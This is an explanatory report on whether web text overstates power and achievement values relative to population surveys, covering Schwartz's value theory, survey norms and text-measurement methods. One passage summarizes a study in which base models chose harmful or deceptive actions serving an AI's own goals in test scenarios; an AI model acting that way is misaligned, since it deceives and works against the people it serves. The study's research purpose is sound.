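# Power and achievement values in web text compared with population surveys

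## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web. Web writing may emphasize money, rank, winning and career success more than people do when surveyed about their values. If so, a model trained on it could learn a distorted picture of what people want, in which power and success rank too high.

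The suspicion contains three separate questions:

1. Does web text mention power and achievement more often than surveys would lead one to expect?
2. How could anyone tell, when surveys produce ratings of importance and text only produces words to count?
3. Do language models rank values as the text does, or as people do?

Web text might contain a lot of talk about power even if the models trained on it rank power low, because developers keep training models after training them on web text. The comparison also needs a *population baseline*, which is the average priorities of a defined population as measured by survey. Survey respondents generally rank power last, so even a modest amount of talk about power on the web could look excessive.

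### Ten values on a circle

Much of the research on values in both web text and population surveys relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom H. Schwartz. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he defined a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Security and independence are values under this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not.

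A person's *value priority* for achievement is how much achievement matters to them compared with their other values. Two people who both call success "important" can therefore have quite different priorities if one of them calls everything important.

Schwartz derived ten values from three problems that every society has to handle: meeting people's bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and keeping groups alive. These values fall into four higher-order categories.

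| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and prestige, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success, shown by competence that meets social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
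| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |

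The rows follow the order of a circle, with conformity and tradition sharing one wedge and security next to power where the circle closes. Schwartz arrived at this order by asking what happens when someone acts on a value. A woman who spends the evening working towards her own promotion has less time to help a friend, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence, and the two lie on opposite sides. Seeking success and seeking authority usually reinforce each other, so achievement and power are adjacent. Both emphasise what Schwartz calls "social superiority and esteem". Power also borders security, because control over people and resources is one way to guard against uncertainty.

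Opposing values conflict within a single act. People do pursue both, as Schwartz (2022) pointed out, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings. The circle also does not show which words appear together. A newspaper story about rents can mention a landlord's wealth and the tenants' claim to fair treatment in one sentence, and a count of values would record both.

The evidence for the circle is broad but not universal. The 1994 article drew on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, and 83 of those samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. Schwartz conceded that this tests the theory only in contemporary literate cultures. Later work extended the samples to 67 nations. The pattern of conflict and compatibility between values recurs across the samples. The weight people give to each value can differ a great deal, and the circle does not imply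 that power must rank low.

The borders between the values are conventions, since neighbouring motives blend into one another. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) could therefore divide the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them students, and found that respondents could distinguish the 19 values.

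### Power and achievement

The original definition of the *power value* combines social status and prestige with control or dominance over people and resources. The 2012 revision split the control part into *power–dominance*, the goal of controlling people, and *power–resources*, the goal of controlling material and social resources. It moved status and prestige into a separate value, *face*, which concerns keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and which lies on the border between power and security. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines power only as control or dominance over people and resources, even in the list of ten values.

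Researchers use two definitions of the power value, an older, wider one that includes status and a newer one that leaves it out. Because talk of reputation and fame is easy to find in web text, the choice of definition alone could considerably change the count of power values there.

The *achievement value* is the goal of personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards. Social standards are the most important part of this definition. Someone who wants to play the piano better with nobody listening is seeking mastery, which Schwartz and colleagues linked to self-direction. They also dropped competence from the definition of achievement, leaving success as other people judge it.

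Questionnaires reduce these definitions to a few short statements. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest wording for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey that asks respondents how much a described person is like them. Achievement has two statements, one about the importance of being very successful and one about the importance of having other people recognise one's achievements. Power–dominance has one statement, about having the power to make others comply, and power–resources has one, about being wealthy. No power statement mentions status, so a desire for recognition will count towards a respondent's achievement score.

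Power and achievement are easy to confuse because both involve esteem. Schwartz distinguishes them in a footnote in *Basic Human Values*, where achievement is about demonstrating successful performance in concrete interaction and power is about attaining or keeping a dominant position in the wider social system. For example, a salesperson who wants the best figures of the quarter is closer to achievement, while one who wants to run the region and keep running it is closer to power.

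### Status, dominance, ambition and agency

Values are things people want, but social psychologists mostly use "power" to mean something people have. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people's standing shows in the words they use about themselves, describes power as the potential to influence others or as control over resources that others value. A judge has this power whether or not she wants it. The paper also distinguishes two routes to *social rank*, a person's position in a hierarchy. *Dominance* works by fear, threat and coercion, while *prestige* is rank that others grant willingly to someone with superior knowledge or skill.

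Dominance in that study is a way of behaving, whereas power–dominance in Schwartz's theory is a goal, so a charming manager who never threatens anyone can still hold it. The meaning of "prestige" also varies. Schwartz originally included prestige in his definition of power, but prestige earned by skill seems closer to achievement. *Status*, a person's standing in the eyes of others, can fit under either power or achievement for the same reason.

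Ambition is easier to classify. Schwartz used "ambitious" as a sample item for achievement, and it belongs there in most contexts, though in everyday English a person can be ambitious for a hospital or for their children.

*Agency* and *communion* come from a different tradition in psychology, which sorts motives along two broad dimensions, getting ahead (agency) and getting along (communion). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives freedom, success and ability as examples of agency, and love, family and friendship as examples of communion. Agency covers more than one value in Schwartz's circle, since success and ability belong to achievement but freedom belongs to self-direction. A model can lean heavily towards agency because it favours the word "freedom", without favouring words for wealth or command, so a finding about agency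 is at best indirect evidence about power.

### Three hard cases

A surgeon may want to be the best for different reasons. If she wants her colleagues to see that she is the best, the value is achievement. If she measures herself only against her own last operation, her motive fits self-direction in the refined theory. If she wants to head the department and decide who operates, the value is power–dominance. She may want all of these at once, and her patients' recovery as well. Most readers would code a sentence such as "she wanted to be the best surgeon in the country" as achievement, but it does not show which of these motives she has.

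The landlord who wants more property may value power–resources, since property is a material resource. But the landlord may also want wealth as a sign of success, which is achievement, or as support in old age, which is personal security. In one earlier study that Schwartz and colleagues reviewed, the survey item about being rich grouped statistically with achievement, while the items about leading and giving orders formed a power factor without it.

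The older questionnaire could misclassify an activist who wants influence for a cause. It counted "influential" as an achievement item, though the 2012 paper describes the item's meaning as closer to power. Rating it highly would have raised her achievement score, even though her goal may be justice for strangers, which is universalism. By the definitions, she does not hold the power value if she wants influence only as a means. The test would be whether she still wanted influence once the cause was won. Social psychologists would still say, correctly in their own terms, that she is seeking power.

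All three cases depend on motive. Survey respondents have some access to their own motives, while someone who counts values in text has only the words and their context. Combining power and achievement as self-enhancement removes errors from confusing the two, but it does not correct the error in the activist's case, and it hides which of the two values accounts for any excess.

### From web text to chatbot

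A *corpus* is a body of text. A model's training corpus differs from the web itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect material from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and harmful content, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources.

In *pretraining*, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its internal numbers to predict text better. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that a base model may reply to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

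*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and often on human judgements of which of two answers is better. To use these judgements, they commonly build a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in a way meant to match human preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well.

Christian and colleagues give the idealised result of that adjustment as a formula. For a given prompt,

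P_new(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(β × reward),

where P_base is the probability that the base model gives to an answer, P_new is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Post-training in this form reweights what the base model already tends to produce. Suppose a base model answers "power" ten times as often as "kindness" when someone asks what matters most in life. To bring the two level, the reward for "kindness", multiplied by β, must exceed that for "power" by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The order in which the finished model ranks values, in its answers, choices or free text, is its *expressed value hierarchy*, and it depends on both factors in the formula.

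### Two senses of "prior"

In statistics, a prior is what one expects before seeing the evidence at hand. People who discuss the values in web text use the word for two things that are easy to confuse.

The first is a property of the text. A *value mention* is a word or passage that refers to a value, approvingly or not, so a sermon against greed and an investment newsletter both mention wealth. The *corpus value profile* is the share of all value mentions that refer to each value. If a corpus contains 1,000 value mentions and 150 of them refer to power, the share of power is 15 per cent. Such a share may not reflect what the writers care about. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) explain in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* that researchers who count values with word lists assume that people refer more often to what matters to them.

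The second is the *learned prior*, a model's leaning towards some values after pretraining and before any later training. Christian and colleagues gave small pretrained models from two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the probabilities of 82 nouns. Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. This difference in learned priors does not show how often either family's pretraining corpus mentions success or love.

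An experiment on a different subject, how AI systems behave, suggests that the learned prior is not simply a copy of the corpus value profile. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive in a way that would serve an AI's own goals. The model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 per cent of the training text, lowered this to 9 per cent. Adding the same quantity of text about badly behaved systems instead raised it only to 51 per cent.

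Equal shares of text thus moved the learned prior by very unequal amounts. The added documents dealt with the situations in the test, which probably helped, but the drop was about as large, from 40 to 6 per cent, on questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents. They also define their version of the prior relative to a persona, as what the base model does when prompted to act as a particular character, in this case an AI assistant. A corpus has one value profile under a given way of counting, but a base model can lean one way when it continues a business magazine and another when it continues a letter home, so any measurement of its learned prior has to specify the prompt.

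## How much importance people give to power and achievement in surveys

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have surveyed people in more than sixty countries about Schwartz's values. On average, respondents rank power last and achievement near the middle. The size of the gap between power and the other values depends on the questionnaire, because each one uses different statements to measure power.

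### Three questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What respondents rate | A power item | An achievement item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey, 56 or 57 items | Abstract values as guiding principles, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance) | Wealth | Ambitious |
| European Social Survey portraits, 21 items | Likeness to a described person, in six steps | Being rich, with a lot of money and expensive things | Being very successful and having people recognise it |
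| Revised portrait questionnaire, 57 items | Likeness to a described person, in six steps | Being the one who tells others what to do | Having ambitions |

The Schwartz Value Survey is the oldest of the three. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) computed the survey's power score from four items: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. These items follow the older, wider definition of power. The achievement items were successful, capable, ambitious and influential.

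Asking people to rate abstract words worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling, so Schwartz developed the portrait method, described in Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022). Respondents read descriptions of people and compare those people with themselves, without ever seeing the word "value".

The European Social Survey used 21 portraits from its first round to its eleventh. Its second power portrait combines wanting respect with wanting people to do what one says. The revised questionnaire avoids such double statements and has three one-sentence portraits for each of the 19 narrower values, so power–dominance and power–resources get separate scores.

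### Centred scores

To compare the priorities of people who use the scale differently, researchers subtract each person's own average:

centred score = mean rating of the items for one value − mean rating of all items

A hypothetical respondent rates the 21 European portraits, with 6 meaning "very much like me". She gives the two power portraits a 2 and a 3 and the two achievement portraits a 4 and a 5, so her raw scores are 2.5 for power and 4.5 for achievement. Her answers add up to 84, a mean of 4.0. Subtracting that mean gives centred scores of −1.5 for power and +0.5 for achievement. A second respondent who rated every portrait one point lower would have raw scores of 1.5 and 3.5 but the same centred scores.

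A person can have a negative centred score for a value without rejecting it. Each person's deviations from their own mean sum to zero, so even a respondent who likes every portrait will have some scores below zero.

Centring has critics, and Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, accept that a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of ticking high or low. Someone who rates everything as important may really care about more things, and centring discards that information. Witte and colleagues still centre their scores, following Schwartz's argument that the trade-off between values is what matters.

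### The common order of values

Schwartz and Bardi wanted to know whether people in different countries rank the ten values alike. They relied mainly on samples from 13 nations, which they call representative or near representative. Finland, France and Chile had national samples, but the Chinese sample included only Shanghai factory workers, the Dutch one only employed men, and the South African one only employed white people in Midrand. None of the 13 nations was in North America. As a check, they added about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. They weighted every nation equally and shifted each sample's scores to an overall mean of 4.00, which removes national differences in how people use the scale.

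| Value | 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
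| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Power ranks last in every column. Achievement ranks sixth in the 13 nations and among teachers, and fourth among students. In the 13 nations, achievement scores 0.87 points below benevolence but 1.50 points above power. Averaging power and achievement into one self-enhancement score gives 3.10, which is 0.75 points from each and so represents neither well.

To check whether the averages held across countries, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each national sample's ten scores with the average of the other samples. The correlation was at least .80 in 83 per cent of samples. Among the 13 nations, it ranged from .80 in Chile to .97 for the white South Africans. The correlations were lowest for student samples from Uganda (.57), Fiji (.62), Nigeria (.64) and Ghana (.66). Respondents in the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight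 to self-direction.

A group's ranking of ten values can correlate highly with the common order even when one value is far from its usual place. The ranking by American students, from seven samples at five universities, correlated .89 with the common order. But they ranked achievement second, with a rating of 4.54, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the norm for students. They also rated power higher than students elsewhere did, at 2.67, though it was still their lowest value. An American baseline for achievement could therefore differ quite a lot from a worldwide one.

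#### Why power comes last

Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the order by what groups need from their members. Groups most need cooperative relations, and then members who put effort into work and solve new problems. Satisfying some of the members' selfish desires comes third, since people who get nothing for themselves stop contributing.

Benevolence serves the most important need directly. Self-direction motivates inventive work and rarely harms anyone. Pursuing power often means exploiting others, which damages relations, but societies have to grant it some legitimacy because it motivates effort and justifies hierarchies. Achievement is a compromise on this account, because the wish to succeed gets people to work on tasks the group values but can also lead them to put more effort into looking good than into the task.

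Schwartz and Bardi's explanation is plausible, but they devised it to fit a ranking of values they already knew. They needed an extra explanation for the African samples, and pointed to large households, averaging more than ten people, where daily life depends on obedience to shared norms.

### Newer averages

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in 49 cultural groups gave the revised questionnaire to 53,472 people. Schwartz and Cieciuch report the median of the groups' centred averages for each of the 19 values. Caring for people close to oneself ranks highest, at 0.79. Achievement is tenth, at 0.08, so it matters about as much to people as their average value does. Power–resources, at −1.33, and power–dominance, at −1.40, rank lowest. Most of the groups were convenience samples, often of students or other young adults, so the figures indicate a typical order of values rather than national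 norms.

Face, the concern with public image that the older definition of power included, has a median of 0.05, almost the same as achievement. A rough average of face and the two kinds of power is −0.90, which is below tradition at −0.72 but half a point higher than dominance alone. Anyone who counts talk of reputation as power in a text therefore needs a baseline that also counts reputation as power.

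The European Social Survey draws random samples of residents aged 15 and over, which makes it a better guide to whole populations. GESIS, a German social science institute, published norms from the 2012 round, which had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries. Power again ranks last of the ten values, with a centred average of −0.80, and achievement ranks seventh, at −0.31. Several rows in the GESIS table are labelled with the wrong value, and the item averages show which ones. For example, the two power portraits average 3.54, but the table lists that figure under security.

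Power scores closer to the other values in this survey than in the revised questionnaire, mostly because of one of its two portraits. The portrait about getting respect and having people do what one says averaged 3.98 out of 6, almost as high as the two achievement portraits (4.03 and 4.04). The portrait of someone who wants to be rich averaged 3.10. Many respondents may have agreed with the first portrait because of the wish for respect.

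Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the ranking of values depended on the choice of items. They split the items of the Schwartz Value Survey into random halves twenty times, and the two halves gave similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of .84. In three quarters of the splits, power moved by at most one rank. This is good evidence that power ranks low on that questionnaire, but the European portraits show that the gap between power and achievement is much less certain.

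The 2012 norms are now old, but researchers can compute newer averages in the same way from the survey's public data for Round 11, which used the same 21 portraits and had fieldwork in 2023 and 2024. Round 12 (2025–26) introduced the 20-item scale, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Sommer and colleagues, who list the new scale's power and achievement statements, expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but say they can't verify this until the data are in. The power score may well fall without any change in what Europeans want, because the new dominance statement drops the reference to respect.

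### Which waves of the World Values Survey help

The World Values Survey, which covers countries well beyond Europe, included Schwartz portraits in waves 5 and 6, according to the IHSN catalogue entries *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021) and *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021). *Resilience of people with chronic medical conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a health study that used the short form, reports that it has 11 portraits for the ten values.

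With so few portraits, these waves measure power by the one about being rich and achievement by one about being very successful. The portrait about success also appears in DataFirst's *World Values Survey South Africa 1982-2013* (2014). A power score from these waves measures the desire for wealth, because they included no question about wanting control over people.

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey dropped the Schwartz portraits. Its master questionnaire has sections on social, economic, religious and ethical values, but none of Schwartz's items. Interviewers asked, for instance, which qualities children should learn at home, with hard work and determination among the choices, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. But a parent can want a hard-working child without caring about recognition, and a person can respect authority without wanting to have it. A comparison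 of web text with wave 7 therefore concerns other attitudes, even if it is described as a comparison of values.

That wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and had its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The newest Schwartz answers from the completed waves therefore date from 2010–2014. The World Values Survey began wave 8 in January 2024 and plans to finish it in 2026.

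### Differences between countries, and whether they are real

The importance of both values varies somewhat between countries. In the revised questionnaire, the middle half of the 49 groups had averages between −1.56 and −1.11 for power–dominance, and between −0.05 and 0.28 for achievement. The upper end of the range for dominance was still below the lower end of the equivalent range for tradition.

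Answers to single items also differ between countries. In wave 6 of the World Values Survey, respondents rated how much they resembled someone who wants to be rich, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Americans averaged 4.59, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021). Respondents in Cyprus averaged 4.18, according to a separate IHSN entry, and Brazilians averaged 4.88, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2014, Wave 6* (2021). Brazilians thus reported the least interest in being rich of the three groups, though these are raw scores and national habits of answering may explain part of the gap.

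The items may also mean different things in different places. Suppose people in two countries want wealth equally, but the portrait sounds greedy in one language and merely sensible in the other. The averages will differ although the wish does not. Survey researchers test for such problems under the name *measurement invariance*, and distinguish three levels:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same items belong to the same values in every country.
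- *Metric invariance* adds that each item is tied to its value equally strongly everywhere, which suggests a shared meaning.
- *Scalar invariance* adds that people who hold a value equally strongly give its items the same ratings on average, wherever they live.

Only scalar invariance would rule out the problem with the greedy-sounding portrait. GESIS tested the European portraits across 29 countries and found metric but not scalar invariance, so it concluded that researchers can compare averages within a country but not between countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find scalar invariance across their 49 groups either.

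Schwartz and Cieciuch had the most trouble with self-enhancement values. Their model, which separates achievement, power–dominance and power–resources, met all three of their criteria for good fit in only 22 groups. After they allowed for the close wording of some items, the model passed the test of configural invariance across all groups and nearly passed the test of metric invariance. It fitted better in more developed countries, and they suggest that people draw fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest where survival is less certain. In the European data, power and achievement are hard to separate even in a rich country. GESIS estimated a correlation of .98 between them in Germany, which means that Germans who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too, although the average ratings differ by about three quarters of a point.

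Rankings of values within a country hold up better under these tests than comparisons between countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that metric invariance is enough to compare the order of values across cultures, and they found it for most of the 19 values. But *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the validation results from Chinese samples as inconsistent, and Schwartz and Bardi found six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, in which respondents did not clearly distinguish several of the values.

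An unattractively worded power item can also lower power's rank within a single country, and tests of invariance between countries will not detect this. The best check is to compare results from different wordings. Power has come last with abstract nouns, with two-sentence portraits and with one-sentence portraits, which would be surprising if one badly phrased item were to blame.

### Who disappears in the average

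People within one country differ from each other far more than country averages do. In the 2012 European data, the standard deviation of centred power scores was 0.92 across all respondents and 0.89 within Germany alone. If scores follow a normal curve, which GESIS considers a fair approximation, about one in five European respondents rated power above the average of all their own values. In Germany, where the average power score was −1.13, about one in ten did. For achievement, the share was more than a third in both Europe and Germany.

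Some of these differences are related to age and education. Younger respondents gave more weight to achievement (correlation with age −.27) and, to a lesser extent, to power (−.14). The importance given to achievement also rose slightly with years of education, while the importance given to power hardly rose. A baseline for people in their twenties would therefore differ from one for all adults, mostly in achievement.

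Witte and colleagues think that averaging people's value rankings is a mistake. The values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict, so a country may contain people with nearly opposite rankings, and the average would match neither. They propose instead to describe a country by how common each type of respondent is. For each of the ten values, they derive the ranking that the circle predicts for someone who puts that value first. The ideal power type ranks power first, then achievement and security, with self-direction and universalism at the bottom. They assign a respondent to a type if the respondent's ranking correlates with the type's ranking at .50 or more.

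This is a good objection to treating the average as a typical citizen, but a weaker one to using it as a baseline, because the average still correctly measures how much weight a population as a whole gives to power. However, a population that ranks power last can still include a small group that cares intensely about it, and the average doesn't show whether that group also writes much of the web text.

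### Whether people admit to wanting power

Survey respondents may understate how much they want to command others, because admitting it to a researcher is awkward. If they do, the survey baseline for power is too low, and an honest writer on the web could look obsessed with power by comparison.

Schwartz and Bardi reply by citing studies in Finland and Israel, which found that people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to their tendency to report values as important. They also note that answers to the Schwartz Value Survey correlate with what people do or intend to do, such as how they vote, which medical specialty they choose and whether they cooperate or compete. These correlations should not appear if the answers were lip service.

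Both replies show only that someone who reports a stronger wish for power than others probably has one. Nearly everyone could still understate that wish by a similar amount, which would lower the average without changing the correlations. Schwartz and Bardi's own theory makes this rather likely, because it attributes the low rank of power to the pressure that groups put on members who pursue it. They hold that people absorb this pressure and come to care less about power, but some people may only have learned to say that they care less.

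In the 2012 European data, respondents would have had to understate the importance they give to power by about half a point on the six-point scale for its true level to equal that of achievement, assuming they reported achievement honestly. That seems possible. In the revised questionnaire, the gap between achievement and power–dominance is about one and a half points, which is harder to explain by understatement. Those respondents answered on paper or online, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer is unlikely to explain the result.

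Round 12 of the European Social Survey does not provide a direct test of whether people rate power as less important in front of an interviewer. It replaces face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people fill in themselves, so ratings of power should rise if interviewers had made respondents modest. But the wording of the items changed in the same round, and either change could explain a higher or lower score.

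## How values are measured in text

The simplest way to measure values in text is to count words from a fixed list. Researchers can also train a program on sentences that people have labelled, or ask a language model to do the labelling.

### Thirty words and a century of newspapers

*A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations* (Bardi, Calogero and Mullen, 2008) uses three words for each of Schwartz's ten values. The words are "power", "strength" and "control" for power, "achievement", "ambition" and "success" for achievement, and "kindness", "charity" and "mercy" for benevolence. Bardi and colleagues took candidate words from Schwartz's questionnaire and a thesaurus, kept only nouns, and avoided words with obvious double meanings.

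They then used Google to check whether the words for one value tend to appear together:

joint probability = pages with both words ÷ average number of pages with each word

"Kindness" appeared on 12.2 million pages, "mercy" on 21.8 million, and both on 1.56 million, which gives a co-occurrence score of 0.09. Pairs of words from the same value also averaged 0.09, compared with 0.05 for pairs from different values. Power words were more strongly associated with each other (0.17) than with words for other values (0.07), but for achievement words the difference was slight (0.06 against 0.05).

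For every year from 1900 to 2000, Bardi and colleagues counted the American newspaper pages that contained all three words for a value. They divided each count by the number of pages containing "the", which is practically every page. Some of the curves follow history quite well. Security words, for example, became much more common at the start of the Second World War and much rarer at its end.

To validate the list, the researchers compared how values rose and fell together in newspapers with how they correlated in the answers of 545 American students. The two patterns correlated at .93. That figure is probably too high, because it rests on 55 correlations, but ten values form only 45 pairs. The other ten seem to be each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1.

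The researchers also matched each value with a public statistic about behaviour. The average correlation was .56 for matching pairs and .07 for other pairs, but the matching correlations for power and achievement were below average. Power words correlated .33 with their matching statistic, the share of the population on active military duty, and an average of .30 with the nine statistics meant for other values. Their correlation with donations to the United Way, a large charity, was much higher, at .79. Achievement words correlated .35 with their matching statistic, patents per head, and .76 with the number of films released.

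The list also gives strange results when the values are compared with each other. The vertical axis of the chart for power runs up to 0.04, or 4 per cent of newspaper pages, while the axes for achievement and benevolence run up to 0.0014 and 0.00028. At face value, power was the most important of these values in American newspapers and benevolence the least, while survey respondents put benevolence first and power last. Bardi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, since they compare each value with itself over time.

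Much of the gap between web text and surveys arises because words associated with power are common in everyday language. "Strength" appeared on 130 million web pages in a Google search, more than ten times as many as "kindness". Requiring a page to contain three words for a value magnifies such differences. If words fell on pages independently, a value whose words were each half as common would match only an eighth as many pages. A newspaper page also carries unrelated stories, so "power" in a notice from the electricity company, "strength" in a boxing report and "control" in an advertisement for rat poison would together make the page count as one about power.

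### The Personal Values Dictionary

A list of thirty words misses most of the ways people talk about values, so Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) built a much longer one in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*.

The candidate words came from an existing map of 3,749 value terms, the 271 words in Schwartz's questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words in a large Google sample of web text. At least two experts judged each word, and the 2,570 words that remained were each assigned to a single value. Assigning each word to only one value keeps the scores from overlapping artificially, but it also requires a decision on borderline words such as "influential".

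Ponizovskiy and colleagues then tested whether the words for a value occur in the same texts, using half of the material from four collections: fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays. They kept the 1,068 words that grouped statistically with their value in at least two collections. The four full collections and a set of Facebook posts together contain 526 million words by 182,197 authors. Nearly two thirds of the words come from Facebook.

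To score a text, a program computes for each value:

score = share of the text's words that belong to this value − share that belong to any value

This resembles the centred scores used in surveys, except that the formula, as the paper words it, subtracts the total over the values instead of the average. Either subtraction leaves the values within a text in the same order.

#### Do the scores match what the authors say about themselves?

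Some of the people whose texts were scored had also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey. The essay writers were 767 people recruited online, who each wrote one essay about their values and another about their past week. In the essays, the scores for seven of the ten values correlated with the writers' own ratings, at between .12 and .31. On Facebook, where nobody had asked people to write about their values, six did, at between .10 and .16. The scores for achievement correlated with people's own ratings in both the essays and the Facebook text, but the scores for power did so in neither.

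| Check | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the final list | 88 | 102 |
| Correlation with own ratings, essays | .17 | −.02 |
| Correlation with own ratings, Facebook | .10 | −.04 |
| Correlation with the category of the same name in LIWC | .47 | .19 |
| Correlation with the author being a woman | −.11 | −.17 |

LIWC, in the fourth row, is a widely used word-counting program with its own word lists for power and achievement. Its power list agrees so poorly with the other one that a study of power in web text could well reach a different result by switching lists.

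Even the achievement correlations are weak. A correlation of .17 means that differences in how people rate achievement account for about 3 per cent of the differences in how often they use achievement words. Use of these words also correlated with self-rated power at least as strongly as with self-rated achievement (.17 for both in the essays, and .13 for power against .10 for achievement on Facebook). The words may therefore indicate a general interest in self-enhancement.

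Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that power words fail as a measure because wanting power is socially undesirable. People who want power would then keep quiet about it, and those who write about it anyway would be people who don't mind what others think. In support, they note that people who used more power words rated self-direction higher (.19 in the essays, .10 on Facebook).

Another explanation is that people often write about power because they object to it. The essay writers who used more power words also rated universalism higher (a correlation of .15), as one would expect if some of them were complaining about injustice. On Facebook the correlation was only .04, so the evidence for this explanation is also weak.

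Scores for power also change a lot over time. Ponizovskiy and colleagues correlated the 2003 and 2004 scores of 1,235 bloggers who posted in both years. The correlations averaged .32, ranging from .16 for power to .63 for tradition. The posts were typically eight months apart, and people's values rarely change that much in that time, so the power score probably depends mostly on what a blogger was writing about.

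Some evidence supports the dictionary. Men used more power words than women in all three collections that recorded gender, and men also rate power higher in surveys. The dictionary does somewhat better at recovering a person's whole order of values, with an average correlation of .41 in the essays and .33 on Facebook. But most people order their values similarly, and the correlations fall to .20 and .10 when the average order is removed. For comparison, people who know someone well reach .66 on the same measure.

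Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that even small correlations give solid estimates for groups if there is enough text. They are right about random noise, which averages out over millions of words. But the correlation for power is about zero, so more text would only give a more precise measure of something other than power.

### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then labels new text. The main source of examples for values is ValuesML, a collection of news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. Trained annotators marked which of Schwartz's 19 narrower values each sentence expresses and whether the value is *attained* or *constrained*. For example, a sentence about a minister who takes over a rival's department shows power–dominance as attained, and one about a court that stops her shows it as constrained.

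Researchers who build classifiers often discard this second piece of information. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the English version of the data, which has 74,231 sentences, many of them machine-translated. They count a value as present if annotators marked it as attained, constrained or unclear. In a related paper, *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), they say they study the presence of values rather than the stance towards them.

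In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested many classifiers on this data and reported the best result for each value. The table combines those results with the label frequencies from their other paper.

| Value | Share of training sentences | Labelled test sentences | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 6.42% | 911 | .395 |
| Power–dominance | 4.63% | 631 | .349 |
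| Power–resources | 5.00% | 805 | .423 |
| Benevolence–caring | 2.29% | 324 | .292 |
| Security–societal | 8.95% | 1,151 | .450 |
| Universalism–nature | 2.05% | 293 | .594 |

F1 combines two measures of accuracy, *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of sentences flagged by the program that annotators also labelled. Recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the program finds.

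F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of .395 for achievement is low. If precision and recall are equal, about six in ten of the sentences the program flags as achievement are flagged wrongly, and it misses about six in ten of the real ones. The figures are also slightly too high, because they are the best of many attempts on the same test sentences.

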